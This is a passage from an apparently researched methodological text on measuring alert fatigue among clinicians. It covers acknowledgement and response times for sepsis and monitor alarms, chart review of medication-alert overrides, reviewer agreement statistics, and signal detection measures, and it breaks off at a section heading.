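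Researchers can learn more by checking what the clinician did next. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019) tracked 616 passive alerts that primary care doctors had opened. The doctors went straight to the patient's record after 34 percent of them. The share was 28 percent for alerts that only gave information and 55 percent for alerts that recommended a medication, but there were only 31 medication alerts. A doctor who closes a sepsis alert in 2 seconds and then opens the patient's laboratory results has probably taken it in, while one who returns to an unrelated task may not have. Eye tracking can test this more directly by recording whether the clinician looked at the text.

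### Acknowledging a sepsis alert

Dwell time is less useful for predictive alerts, because clinicians do much of the resulting work away from the screen. Passive alerts have no dwell time if the clinician never has to close them. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how long clinicians take to acknowledge a sepsis alert.

Harrison et al. (2017), in *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians*, compared two ways of delivering alerts in an intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Real alerts appeared as a passive yellow icon in the unit's record system, and simulated ones arrived as text pages. The 12 participating clinicians were supposed to acknowledge both kinds by email. They acknowledged 51 percent of the 156 pages, in a median of 2 minutes, and 3 percent of the 148 icons, in a median of 274 minutes.

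The second median is based on five alerts. Harrison et al. list alert fatigue among the likely reasons for the poor response, along with interruption, human error and information overload. The poor response may also have simpler causes. Participants said that staff did not use the record system consistently, so some may never have seen the icon. Staff who did see it could treat the patient without emailing the researchers.

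*Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* found that clinicians at the Mayo Clinic's hospital in Florida took much longer to acknowledge pages, with a median of 102 minutes. The median for alerts in the record system was 169 minutes, but the difference between pages and these alerts could be due to chance. Most of the gap between 2 and 102 minutes probably comes from how the two studies measured acknowledgement. The 2-minute figure covers only the half of the pages that clinicians answered, and they could reply with one email. In Florida, clinicians eventually acknowledged every alert, but they had to log in to the record system first, and many treated the patient before doing so. One clinician acknowledged an alert 34 hours after it was sent, long after their 12-hour shift had ended.

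Time to treatment hardly differed between the Florida groups. Among patients who received all the recommended first treatments, staff completed them a median of 164 minutes after a page and 159 minutes after an alert in the record system. An analyst who looked only at acknowledgement times might have concluded that the record system delayed care by more than an hour.

Response time also depends on when measurement starts. San Diego's alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart, which could be some time after the score had crossed the threshold. Response time measured from the crossing therefore includes time when nobody could have seen the alert. That is the right measure of how quickly the whole system reaches a patient, but a study of clinicians' fatigue should measure from when the alert appears on screen.

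### Alerts that nobody answers

Suppose a sepsis alert fires 100 times, and clinicians answer 60 of the alerts with a median response time of 10 minutes and never answer the other 40. The median for all 100 alerts is longer than 10 minutes, because it is roughly the time of the 50th fastest answer, while the 10 minutes is roughly the time of the 30th.

The pages in Minnesota show how large the difference can be. Clinicians answered 80 of 156. If nobody ever answered the other 76, the median response time for all the pages falls between the 78th and 79th fastest answers. A quarter of the answers took 32 minutes or longer, so that median is at least 32 minutes, compared with the reported 2 minutes. The icons have no such median, because clinicians answered far fewer than half of them.

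A low response rate can make a team look faster. If clinicians stopped answering the alerts they used to answer slowly, the median response time for answered alerts would fall.

Some alerts have no end time because the researchers stopped watching. In the example, suppose that 20 of the 40 patients with unanswered alerts left the ward after 10 minutes, and that the other 20 were still waiting when the study stopped following them after an hour. Time-to-event analysis, also called survival analysis, uses the information that the first 20 alerts went unanswered for at least 10 minutes. It then removes them from the group still waiting:

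| Period | Waiting at the start | Answered | Left the ward at the end | Estimated share still unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 minutes | 100 | 30 | 20 | 70% |
| 10 to 30 minutes | 50 | 20 | 0 | 42% |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 30 | 10 | 0 | 28% |

For each period, the analyst multiplies the previous share of alerts still unanswered by the fraction of waiting alerts that stayed unanswered during the period. In the second row, 30 of the 50 waiting alerts stayed unanswered, so the share is 70 percent × 30/50, or 42 percent. If answers were evenly spread within each period, the share would reach 50 percent after about 25 minutes, which is the estimated median. The estimate would be 10 minutes if the analyst left out all the unanswered alerts, and 30 minutes if the analyst assumed that clinicians would never have answered the alerts for the 20 patients who left. A Kaplan-Meier curve uses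 the same calculation at each response instead of for each period.

The method assumes that clinicians would have answered the removed alerts at the same rate as the others. This is doubtful if patients left the ward for intensive care, since they were probably sicker and someone may already have responded. The method also does not suit alerts that can no longer be answered, for example because the patient has died. For those, it is better to report the share of all alerts that clinicians answered within a fixed time. Evaluations of TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, report this share for 1 and 3 hours.

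A median response time can mislead when it leaves out responses that came after a fixed cutoff. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed the rooms of ten infants in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit for *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*. They counted a response only if a nurse entered within 90 seconds of an alarm. When the nurse was out of the room, 26 percent of alarms had a response by this definition, with a median time of 55 seconds. The median for all those alarms must be longer than 90 seconds, because nearly three-quarters had no response by then.

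Many of the alarms would have stopped before a nurse could reach the room. Low-oxygen alarms, the most common type, lasted a median of 10 seconds. In a questionnaire, nurses said they checked their handheld devices and considered what they knew about the infant before deciding whether to go. They responded faster to unstable infants. At least some of the missing responses were therefore probably decisions to wait.

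Researchers can also measure how long the problem behind a medication alert lasts, without using clicks. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (2024) counted how many days each of 11,428 alerts stayed on display. In 6,413 cases, the alert disappeared while the prescription continued, which suggests that someone had changed the dose or stopped another drug. This approach works less well for sepsis alerts, because a patient's risk score can fall without anyone responding.

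### Filming the response

Logs rarely show when a clinician reaches the bedside, but cameras can record it. The most detailed studies are of bedside monitor alarms, which sound when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level crosses a limit. These alarms are far more frequent than predictive alerts, but they also concern the patient's condition and may require someone to go and check on the patient.

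Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia for 210 hours. They timed alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, stopping the clock when the nurse entered or looked in through a window or door. Reviewers also judged whether each alarm was actionable, meaning that it correctly showed a problem that led to an intervention or consultation, or should have done. The researchers then compared response times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours:

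| Nonactionable alarms in previous 2 hours | Intensive care: half answered by | Intensive care: 75% answered by | Ward: half answered by | Ward: 75% answered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, nurses responded much more slowly after many nonactionable alarms. On the ward, the median response time was lowest in the group with the most alarms, but the time by which nurses had answered three-quarters of the alarms more than tripled. Medians alone would not have shown this slowdown.

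The analysis used Kaplan-Meier curves but left out 108 alarms that sounded near the end of a recording and had no response before the cameras stopped. The curves could have included these alarms as unanswered up to that point. Leaving them out probably made response times look somewhat shorter, because slow responses were more likely to come after the recording ended.

Bonafide and colleagues say alarm fatigue could explain the slower responses. But the study was too small to adjust for workload, and 99 percent of the ward alarms were nonactionable. Nurses who had already checked a restless child several times could reasonably take longer to check again.

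A larger study by the same group, covering 100 children and 38 nurses, weakened the case for fatigue. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time after adjusting for several other factors. Nurses caring for one patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, while those caring for more than two took 10.6. Nurses also responded more slowly when family members were in the room, perhaps because a relative could call for help.

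The adjusted median response time in the larger study was 10.4 minutes, but Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that responses to actionable alarms took less than a minute on average. It credits the nurses with predicting which alarms would matter. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, so this average is uncertain. The definition of "actionable" may also favour quick responses, because an alarm that a nurse attended was more likely to lead to an intervention. Reviewers reduced this problem by also counting unwitnessed alarms that had warranted action.

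Filming takes a lot of work. MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*, report that three team members spent about 3,370 hours on the larger study to produce and review 551 hours of usable recordings. The method would be even less practical for sepsis alerts, because they are rare. A San Diego nurse who worked 150 hours a month and received 1.65 alerts in that time would see about six in 551 hours. Researchers could get more data by combining alert logs with the recorded times of examinations and blood draws, though staff sometimes record these late.

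### Times that would suggest fatigue

A growing delay before clinicians respond to true alerts would be better evidence of fatigue, provided their workload and the severity of their patients' illness stay the same. An accelerated failure-time model can test for this. It estimates how many times longer a response takes when one factor changes and the others do not, and it can include unanswered alerts. In the 2015 Philadelphia study, such a model estimated that responses after 80 or more nonactionable alarms took three times as long in intensive care, and twice as long on the ward, as responses after fewer than 30. The larger study shows why the model should also include workload and patient factors.

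With those factors held constant, changes over several months could mean different things:

| Change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Clinicians close alerts sooner but respond to true ones as quickly as before | They recognise the alert faster |
| They respond later to false alerts only | They have learned to tell true alerts from false ones |
| They respond later to both | Fatigue or growing distrust of the model |

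In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) found that staff in three Swedish emergency departments confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132. Staff took one second longer to confirm a low-severity alarm for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour, but one second longer to confirm a high-severity alarm only for every 128 additional alarms an hour. Prioritizing would produce this pattern, whereas general fatigue should have slowed responses to high-severity alarms more noticeably. The study had no data on which alarms were true, and busy hours bring more patients as well as more alarms.

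For sepsis, the reference standard can hide delays that would point to fatigue. Because Sepsis-3 usually depends on a clinician having ordered a culture and antibiotics, a true alert that a fatigued clinician ignores can be counted as false and left out of the response times for true alerts. Those times could then stay short while clinicians missed more patients with sepsis. Researchers can reduce this problem by having reviewers judge a sample of the unanswered alerts without knowing how clinicians responded.

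## Chart review of whether overrides were appropriate

Clicks, later orders and response times show what clinicians did about an alert, but not whether they were right to override it. To find out, researchers have other clinicians read the patient's record and judge whether the override was clinically justified. The appropriateness rate is the share of overrides that these reviewers judge to be justified.

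### From the log to a verdict

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) used this procedure in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. They studied alerts that primary care staff in Boston received when they prescribed a drug that was unsafe, or needed a different dose, for a patient with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts in three years. That was too many to review, so the researchers sampled 300.

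Six physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote the criteria. Reviewers would first check whether the patient's kidney function had been steadily poor over the previous six months or had only dipped. They would then search the notes and laboratory results for evidence supporting the prescriber's stated reason, such as that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Finally, they would check whether the prescriber had tried a substitute drug or begun with a low dose. The group tested the criteria on 50 random overrides and revised them until its members agreed on more than 90 percent.

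One researcher extracted the relevant facts from each record, and a physician then reviewed each case. They knew that some prescribers might be frequent overriders, but not which ones. A third reviewer settled disagreements. After excluding duplicates, cancelled prescriptions and cases with missing records, the team had judgments on 289 overrides.

Each type of alert needs its own criteria. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides in the Intensive Care Unit*, Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018) counted the override of an allergy alert as inappropriate only if the record documented the allergy, the reaction involved the immune system, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and staff were not deliberately desensitising the patient to it.

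The choice of sample affects the result as much as the criteria do. In Riyadh, Alsaidan and colleagues reviewed a similar number of overrides for most alert types, so duplicate-drug alerts made up only 12 percent of their sample, although they were 80 percent of the hospitals' alerts. They judged 79 percent of the sampled overrides appropriate. Weighting each alert type by how often doctors actually overrode it raises the rate to about 87 percent.

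### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who approve most overrides will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Rehr and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 94 percent of cases, and the final appropriateness rate was 66 percent. If each reviewer had approved 66 percent of overrides at random, they would have agreed on 55 percent of cases (0.66 × 0.66 where both approved, plus 0.34 × 0.34 where both rejected). Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or 0.87, which matches the published value.

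Most reviews of medication alerts have similarly high kappa values. Poly and colleagues found a range of 0.79 to 0.97, and the Boston kidney study reached 0.93. A high kappa means that the reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, but the criteria could still be too strict or too lenient.

A low kappa can also be misleading. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), three clinicians reviewed 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. Their kappa for whether the alerts were appropriate was only 0.47. But in the final verdict just 7.3 percent of the alerts were appropriate, and reviewers who reject that many will agree about 86 percent of the time by chance. If the individual reviewers' rates were close to the final one, a kappa of 0.47 means that they agreed on about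 93 percent of alerts, almost as often as Rehr and colleagues' reviewers.

The Seoul reviewers' kappa was lower for the doctors' responses, at 0.28. By the same calculation, they disagreed on about 10 percent of the responses, or nearly 40. They eventually judged 23 responses inappropriate. Because they disagreed on more responses than that, the count depended heavily on how they settled their disagreements.

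### Judging the alert and the response separately

A review limited to overrides misses the doctor who accepts bad advice. McCoy and colleagues dealt with this in a framework published in 2012, which asks reviewers to judge the alert and the clinician's response separately. There are four combinations:

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | **Successful alert.** The patient's kidneys are failing, and the doctor lowers the dose as advised | **Non-adherence.** The doctor keeps the full dose, with nothing in the record to justify it |
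| Inappropriate alert | **Justifiable override.** A penicillin allergy warning comes from an old error in the record, and the doctor prescribes penicillin anyway | **Unintended adverse consequence.** The doctor believes the mistaken warning and chooses a less effective antibiotic |

McCoy and colleagues applied the framework to drug alerts for hospital patients with sudden kidney injury. This is the study in which the override rate was 82 percent by the log and 53 percent with a chart search. HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* reports that reviewers considered 391 of the 487 alerts appropriate and 82 of the responses inappropriate. Clinicians initially overrode 400 alerts, so the reviewers accepted the response to at least 318 of those. In many cases the clinician had closed the alert and changed the drug later.

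Under the framework, reviewers also consider how urgently the patient needed a response. When clinicians changed or stopped a drug before the patient went home, they took a median of 13 hours to do so. Whether that is soon enough may depend on the drug.

Park and colleagues adapted the framework for passive alerts, which appeared as text beside the order and did not ask for a reason. They added a category for responses that nobody could judge from the chart:

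| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Inappropriate alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Doctors responded inappropriately to only 6 percent of the alerts overall, but to 15 of the 28 (54 percent) that deserved attention. The overall rate is low mainly because most of the alerts were ones that doctors were right to ignore, and 340 of the 353 appropriate responses were to such alerts. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for emergency alerts in general, because Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 types of alert that doctors often overrode, expecting them to be less relevant. The 54 percent also comes from very few cases.

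The Seoul review found a further error in the alert log. According to the log, doctors overrode 200 of the 382 alerts and followed the other 182. But the charts showed that many doctors withdrew the order when the alert appeared and placed it again within 48 hours. Counting those cases as overrides brought the total to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were really overrides. Searching the charts sharply lowered the acceptance rate here, but raised it in the studies that Hussain and colleagues reviewed, because the Seoul researchers were looking for a different kind of later order.

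Studies also disagree about what makes an alert appropriate. Alsaidan and colleagues called an alert appropriate if it had fired according to its own rule, and they judged the override by the patient's circumstances. By these standards, 246 of the 307 alerts and 244 of the overrides were appropriate, so in at least 183 cases both the alert and its override were appropriate. Park and colleagues called an alert appropriate only if it suited the patient and helped the doctor, so an alert could not be appropriate if the doctor was right to override it. This difference in definition probably explains much of the gap between the 80 percent of alerts judged appropriate in Riyadh and the 7 percent in Seoul.

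### How many overrides reviewers approve

The largest body of evidence comes from Boston. Nanji and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 52.6 percent of 157,483 outpatient alerts, and reviewed 600 of those overrides. They later studied alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covered only drug interaction alerts and reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 outpatient prescribers with the highest override rates. A 2018 study led by Wong, separate from the Wong study of the Epic Sepsis Model, reviewed overrides in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital.

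| Study | Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanji and colleagues, outpatients | Many types of medication alert | 52.6% | 53% of 600 |
| Nanji and colleagues, inpatients | Many types of medication alert | 73.3% | About 60% |
| Slight and colleagues | Drug interactions, frequent overriders only | 60.2% of all such alerts | 68.2% of 496 |
| Cho and colleagues | Kidney alerts, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% of 289 |
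| Wong, intensive care | Five types of medication alert | 88.5% | 81.6% of 2,448 |
| Park and colleagues | 20 often overridden alerts, emergency department | 92.9% of those reviewed | 95.8% of 355 |

A higher override rate does not mean more inappropriate overrides. If the reviewed overrides were typical, the outpatient prescribers studied by Nanji and colleagues inappropriately overrode about 25 of every 100 alerts, and the inpatient prescribers about 29. Staff in Wong's intensive care units overrode the largest share of alerts of the three groups, but inappropriately overrode only about 16 of every 100. The intensive care estimate is rough because that review covered only selected alerts within each type.

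In the outpatient study, as Poly and colleagues report, prescribers overrode kidney and allergy alerts at nearly the same rate, 78.0 and 77.4 percent. Reviewers judged 12 percent of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92 percent of the allergy overrides. At least 69 of every 100 kidney alerts therefore should have been followed, compared with at most 29 of every 100 allergy alerts, even if every accepted allergy alert was correct. Prescribers who judged each alert individually should have overridden a much larger share of the allergy alerts than of the kidney alerts.

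Ray and colleagues would expect general fatigue to produce these similar override rates for alerts of very different value. Other alert types fit that explanation less well, because the same prescribers overrode only 29 percent of duplicate-drug alerts, even though reviewers approved most of those overrides. Perhaps the prescribers found duplicates easy to recognise and correct, but underestimated the danger of common drugs for patients with weak kidneys.

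### Whether heavy overriders override badly

A clinician who has stopped reading alerts should override more of them than colleagues do, and a larger share of those overrides should be inappropriate. Most chart reviews cannot test this because they pool all clinicians' overrides. Cho and colleagues could test it because they sampled frequent overriders separately. Among the 40 prescribers who had each received more than 20 kidney alerts, they took 200 overrides from the 25 who overrode most often and 100 from the rest.

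| | 25 most frequent overriders | Other prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 95.0% | 78.9% |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 28.4% | 31.6% |
| Appropriate overrides per 100 alerts | 27 | 25 |
| Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts | 68 | 54 |

The last two rows, which combine the override rates with the verdicts, suggest that frequent overriders judge alerts less well than other prescribers, although Cho and colleagues describe the two appropriateness rates as fairly similar. Frequent overriders declined about 16 more alerts per 100 than the others did, and about 14 of those 16 extra overrides were inappropriate.

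This is roughly what habitual overriding would produce, but the estimate is uncertain. The comparison group had only 95 usable overrides, from ten prescribers, and the two groups may have treated different kinds of patients. The comparison prescribers were also far from careful, with an override rate of almost 80 percent. The review did not include the 544 prescribers with 20 alerts or fewer, who overrode 70 percent on average.

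Results for individual drugs were inconsistent. For the diabetes drug metformin, reviewers approved 21 percent of overrides by physicians in the high group and 54 percent by physicians in the other group. For hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, they approved 41 percent in the high group and 25 percent in the other group. Only the metformin difference was statistically significant, and it was one of many comparisons.

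Cho and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the most frequent overriders of kidney alerts also stood out for overriding alerts about older patients, drug interactions and allergies. This is some evidence that frequent overriding does not generally come from disagreement about one drug, as when a physician reads every metformin alert but overrides it because they think the kidney limits are too cautious. A general distrust of the system could still explain the pattern.

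### Overrides and harm

Wong's intensive care study tested whether pharmacists' judgments of overrides were related to patient harm. Two pharmacists judged whether the overrides were appropriate. Reviewers who could not see those judgments then looked for adverse drug events, meaning injuries from medication, in the 1,636 cases where the patient had received the drug. They found 56, at rates of 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

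The sixfold difference suggests that the criteria did identify the riskier overrides, but it is less clear how much of the harm the overrides caused. The reviewers were sure that the drug was responsible in only 4 of the 56 events. The most common event was a QT interval above 500 milliseconds on the heart monitor, which signals a risk of dangerous heart rhythms but is not an injury in the ordinary sense. The pharmacists' criteria took account of the patient's QT interval before the drug, so an override was more likely to be judged inappropriate if the patient's interval was already long. Such a patient was also more likely to pass 500 milliseconds whatever the doctor prescribed.

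The size of the difference is also less certain than the published figures suggest. The study reports an odds ratio of 6.14 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.63 to 7.71, but with only 56 events, a standard calculation would give an interval at least as wide as 3.6 to 10.4.

In two of the cases, doctors ordered a drug even though the patient had a documented reaction to it and alternatives were available. Both patients had a similar reaction. Wong told HealthLeaders that these doctors saw so many alerts that they may never have noticed the warning.

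### Approved but never read

Reviewers could approve an override even if the prescriber never read the alert. In Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, prescribers overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts, and reviewers judged 92 percent of those overrides appropriate. A prescriber who closed every allergy alert unread would therefore have been right at least 71 percent of the time, and a chart reviewer could not have known that the alerts went unread. When most alerts are unhelpful, careless overrides seem appropriate for the same reason that most overrides of sepsis alerts are of false alerts.

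An appropriateness rate therefore depends on the alerts at least as much as on the clinicians. In Nanji and colleagues' inpatient study, reviewers judged 98 percent of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts appropriate, compared with 2.2 percent of overrides of kidney alerts. This is probably because duplicate alerts are usually safe to ignore and kidney alerts are not. The hospital's doctors are unlikely to have thought hard about nearly every duplicate alert and almost never about kidney alerts.

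Inappropriate overrides are somewhat better evidence of inattention, but they have other causes too. The doctor may have read the alert and not known the risk, or may have followed a consultant's advice that the chart does not mention.

### How much the criteria matter

Reviewers can judge similar overrides very differently. Rehr and colleagues judged all 15 drug-interaction overrides in their sample inappropriate, while Wong's reviewers judged 82 percent appropriate. Both studies covered two medical, two neurological and two surgical intensive care units in 2016, probably the same ones, and most of the interactions in both affected the QT interval. Rehr and colleagues considered an override inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk, however rare the harm. Wong's criteria took into account the patient's situation, including the baseline QT interval and whether the patient already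 took the drug at home.

Rehr and colleagues also used a different sample, reviewing only overrides for which the clinician had chosen the reason "Inaccurate warning". A warning about a real but small risk is accurate, so the clinicians' stated reason was wrong even if prescribing the drug was defensible.

The two outpatient studies of kidney alerts in Boston also differ. Nanji and colleagues judged 12 percent of overrides appropriate, while Cho and colleagues judged 29 percent appropriate. Clinicians overrode 78 percent of the alerts in both studies. The studies cover the same three years and apparently the same prescribers, since Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports 1,718 prescribers in Nanji and colleagues' study, and Cho and colleagues give the same number for their practices. Differences in the samples and the criteria must therefore account for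 most of the gap. A hospital could look much better or much worse than average depending on which study it compared its own result with.

Slight and colleagues first sorted 496 overrides mainly by drug pair. They classed 158 as inappropriate, for instance because the combination raised the risk of dangerously low blood pressure. An academic pharmacist then read the charts for the other 338 to see whether prescribers had done what they said they would do, and in 214 cases they had. The share of overrides judged appropriate is 68 percent by the first test alone, and 43 percent if the promised follow-up is also required.

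Prescribers broke the promise "will monitor" most often, as Hussain and colleagues also noted in their review. Slight and colleagues set a deadline for each test, such as three days for methotrexate, two weeks for digoxin and 12 weeks for creatine kinase, an enzyme that signals muscle damage. Prescribers ordered the test in time for 43 of 121 overrides. When they promised to adjust the dose, they did so or arranged suitable monitoring in 21 of 35 cases.

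A missing test does not show that the prescriber ignored the alert. A prescriber may read a warning about digoxin, sensibly decide to prescribe the drug and check its level, and then forget to order the test. The patient is at risk whether the prescriber ignored the alert or forgot the test. But an automatic order for the test might help the prescriber who forgot, while fewer alerts might not.

Chart review supported some stated reasons more often than others. When prescribers said that the patient had already tolerated the combination, the pharmacist found that enough time had passed to support this in 63 of 78 cases. The notes contained a possible justification for 70 of the 80 overrides marked "other" without any explanation, which an analyst relying on the log alone would have missed. Only 22 of 493 clinicians used "inaccurate warning", the reason that Rehr and colleagues studied, and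 it accounted for 1 percent of overrides, which suggests that those who chose it did so deliberately. Reviewers judged 83 percent of the allergy overrides with this reason and 70 percent of the dose overrides appropriate.

Charts also leave things out. A patient may have taken two drugs together safely under a doctor outside the hospital's network, and a prescriber may have discussed the risk with the patient without writing it down. Reviewers have to decide what to assume when the chart gives no reason for an override. They penalise clinicians who write short notes if they assume there was no justification, but giving the benefit of the doubt means approving some overrides that nobody thought about. Asking the clinician soon after the override would help, as Rehr and colleagues point out, but that isn't possible when the review happens months later.

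Hindsight can bias reviewers. If they know that a patient later bled, an interaction may look more dangerous than it seemed at the time. Wong's study hid the verdicts on overrides from the reviewers who looked for harm, which removes one source of bias. Hiding later events from the reviewers who judge the overrides is equally useful.

### Reviewing overrides of sepsis alerts

All 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review of override appropriateness covered medication alerts. Comparable chart reviews of overridden sepsis or deterioration alerts seem to be rare, so a hospital that wants to do one has to adapt a method developed for medication alerts.

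Reviewers of a medication alert can often start from a published limit. The Boston system suggested an alternative to hydrochlorothiazide if the patient's kidneys cleared less than 30 millilitres of blood a minute, and reviewers could check that number. Sepsis alerts have no equivalent limit, so reviewers have to judge how ill the patient was at a particular moment and what a sensible clinician would have done with the information then available.

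Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, because a fast pulse, a fever and confusion have many other causes. Suppose that two reviewers each find sepsis in 12 of 100 patients with an alert, and agree on 86 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 79, so kappa is only 0.34. The reviewers disagree about 14 patients, which is more than the 12 that each thinks have sepsis. The judgment of whether an override was appropriate would therefore often depend on the reviewer.

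Asking reviewers about the action instead of the diagnosis could reduce this problem. One reviewer might put a patient's risk of sepsis at 15 percent and another at 40 percent. They would give different answers to "Did this patient have sepsis?", but they would agree that someone should have gone to the bedside if the threshold for acting was 10 percent. Reviewers could record whether the patient needed a response, how soon, and whether anyone had already provided it. When there is too little evidence to decide, a category like Park and colleagues' "could not be judged" is better than a forced answer.

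Reviewers also need to judge the alert and the response separately. If a patient has sepsis and is already receiving antibiotics, the alert is true and the override is appropriate. Alsaidan and colleagues' definitions allow this combination, but Park and colleagues' do not. Without it, reviewers would have to call either the alert false or the override inappropriate.

Hindsight is a greater danger with predictive alerts than with medication alerts. A reviewer who knows that a patient went into septic shock overnight will easily find warning signs in the afternoon's chart. Showing reviewers only what was in the record when the alert appeared guards against this, but it can hide good care, because a doctor who examines a patient at noon may not write the note until three. Reviewers could also see late notes about earlier examinations, with anything about the outcome removed, but preparing such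 records takes extra work.

Documentation may be less detailed too. A nurse who sees the patient sitting up and eating lunch may click "no infection suspected" and write nothing more. Several people may also share the decision. Cho and colleagues left physician assistants out of their comparison of professions because they could not tell whether the assistant or the supervising physician had responded to the alert. This problem would be very common with sepsis alerts, which often go to a nurse who then calls a doctor.

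Random sampling works poorly when sepsis is rare among the overrides. In the earlier example of the clinician who read each alert, 2 of 80 overrides were for patients with sepsis. A sample of 300 overrides by such clinicians would include only seven or eight patients with sepsis, too few to say much about the errors that matter most. Researchers could include more patients who were later diagnosed with sepsis, mix them with others so that reviewers cannot guess the diagnosis, and weight the results to match the true proportions. They would need automated sepsis labels to find those patients, and these labels are sometimes wrong.

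In the Sydney study of blood cultures, Li and colleagues counted 257 patients who had a sepsis diagnosis but no culture ordered after their alert. Reviewers could start with those charts and count how many patients had received antibiotics anyway, how many had an infection that began days after the alert, and how many had clear signs of sepsis at the time of the alert but no recorded response.

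## Comparing responses to true and false alerts

A hospital that knows which patients had sepsis can check its clinicians' responses without sending every chart to a reviewer, by comparing the shares of true and false alerts they accepted. In the earlier example, two clinicians each overrode 80 of 100 alerts. The one who read the alerts accepted 83 percent of the true ones and 11 percent of the false ones, while the one who overrode at random accepted 20 percent of each.

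### Discrimination and the response criterion

Signal detection theory converts these two shares into standard measures. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes it as a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence. Applied to alerts, it assumes that each patient gives the clinician some impression of how likely sepsis is. Patients with sepsis give a stronger impression on average than patients without it, but the two groups overlap. The usual version assumes that the impressions in each group follow a bell curve and that the two curves have the same width. The clinician accepts the alert if the impression exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. Raising the criterion reduces acceptance of both true and false alerts.

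Let *H* be the share of true alerts that the clinician accepts and *F* the share of false alerts. Then

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a normal score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. A share of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1.

Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a clinician who cannot tell true alerts from false ones. The response criterion (*c*) is positive for a clinician who is reluctant to accept alerts of either kind, negative for one who accepts them readily, and 0 when the share of true alerts overridden equals the share of false alerts accepted. The clinician who read the alerts has a d′ of 2.2 and a *c* of 0.1, while the one who overrode at random has a d′ of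 0 and a *c* of 0.8.

Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018), in *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, show why the two measures need separating. They gave 216 English family doctors 44 invented patients who might have lung cancer, half of whom needed urgent referral under risk-based guidelines. The doctors' d′ averaged 0.77 and ranged from −0.28 to 1.91. Doctors at practices where a larger share of urgent referrals turned out to be cancer had a stricter criterion but no better discrimination. Similarly, a sepsis team whose accepted alerts are mostly true may have a strict criterion rather than good discrimination.

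Ong and Coiera applied the theory to hospital alerts about infection control precautions, sorting the alerts into hits, misses, false alarms and true negatives. These alerts should be easier to score than sepsis alerts, because a laboratory test can usually show whether the patient carries the infection.

### What fatigue would do to the two measures

A clinician who has been reading every alert might keep reading them all but demand stronger evidence before accepting one, or might start reading only half and close the rest.

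| | True alerts accepted (*H*) | False alerts accepted (*F*) | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every alert | 83% | 11% | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Reads every alert, demands stronger evidence | 57% | 2% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Reads half, closes the rest unread | 42% | 6% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Accepts 20% at random | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.8 |

When clinicians close alerts unread, d′ falls and *c* rises. If *c* rises while d′ stays steady, the cause is less clear. The clinician may be weary and less willing to act on alerts but still looking at each patient, or may have sensibly adjusted to an inaccurate model. A fall in d′ is therefore the better sign of inattention, although it can also mean that the patients have become harder to diagnose.

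### TREWS at five hospitals

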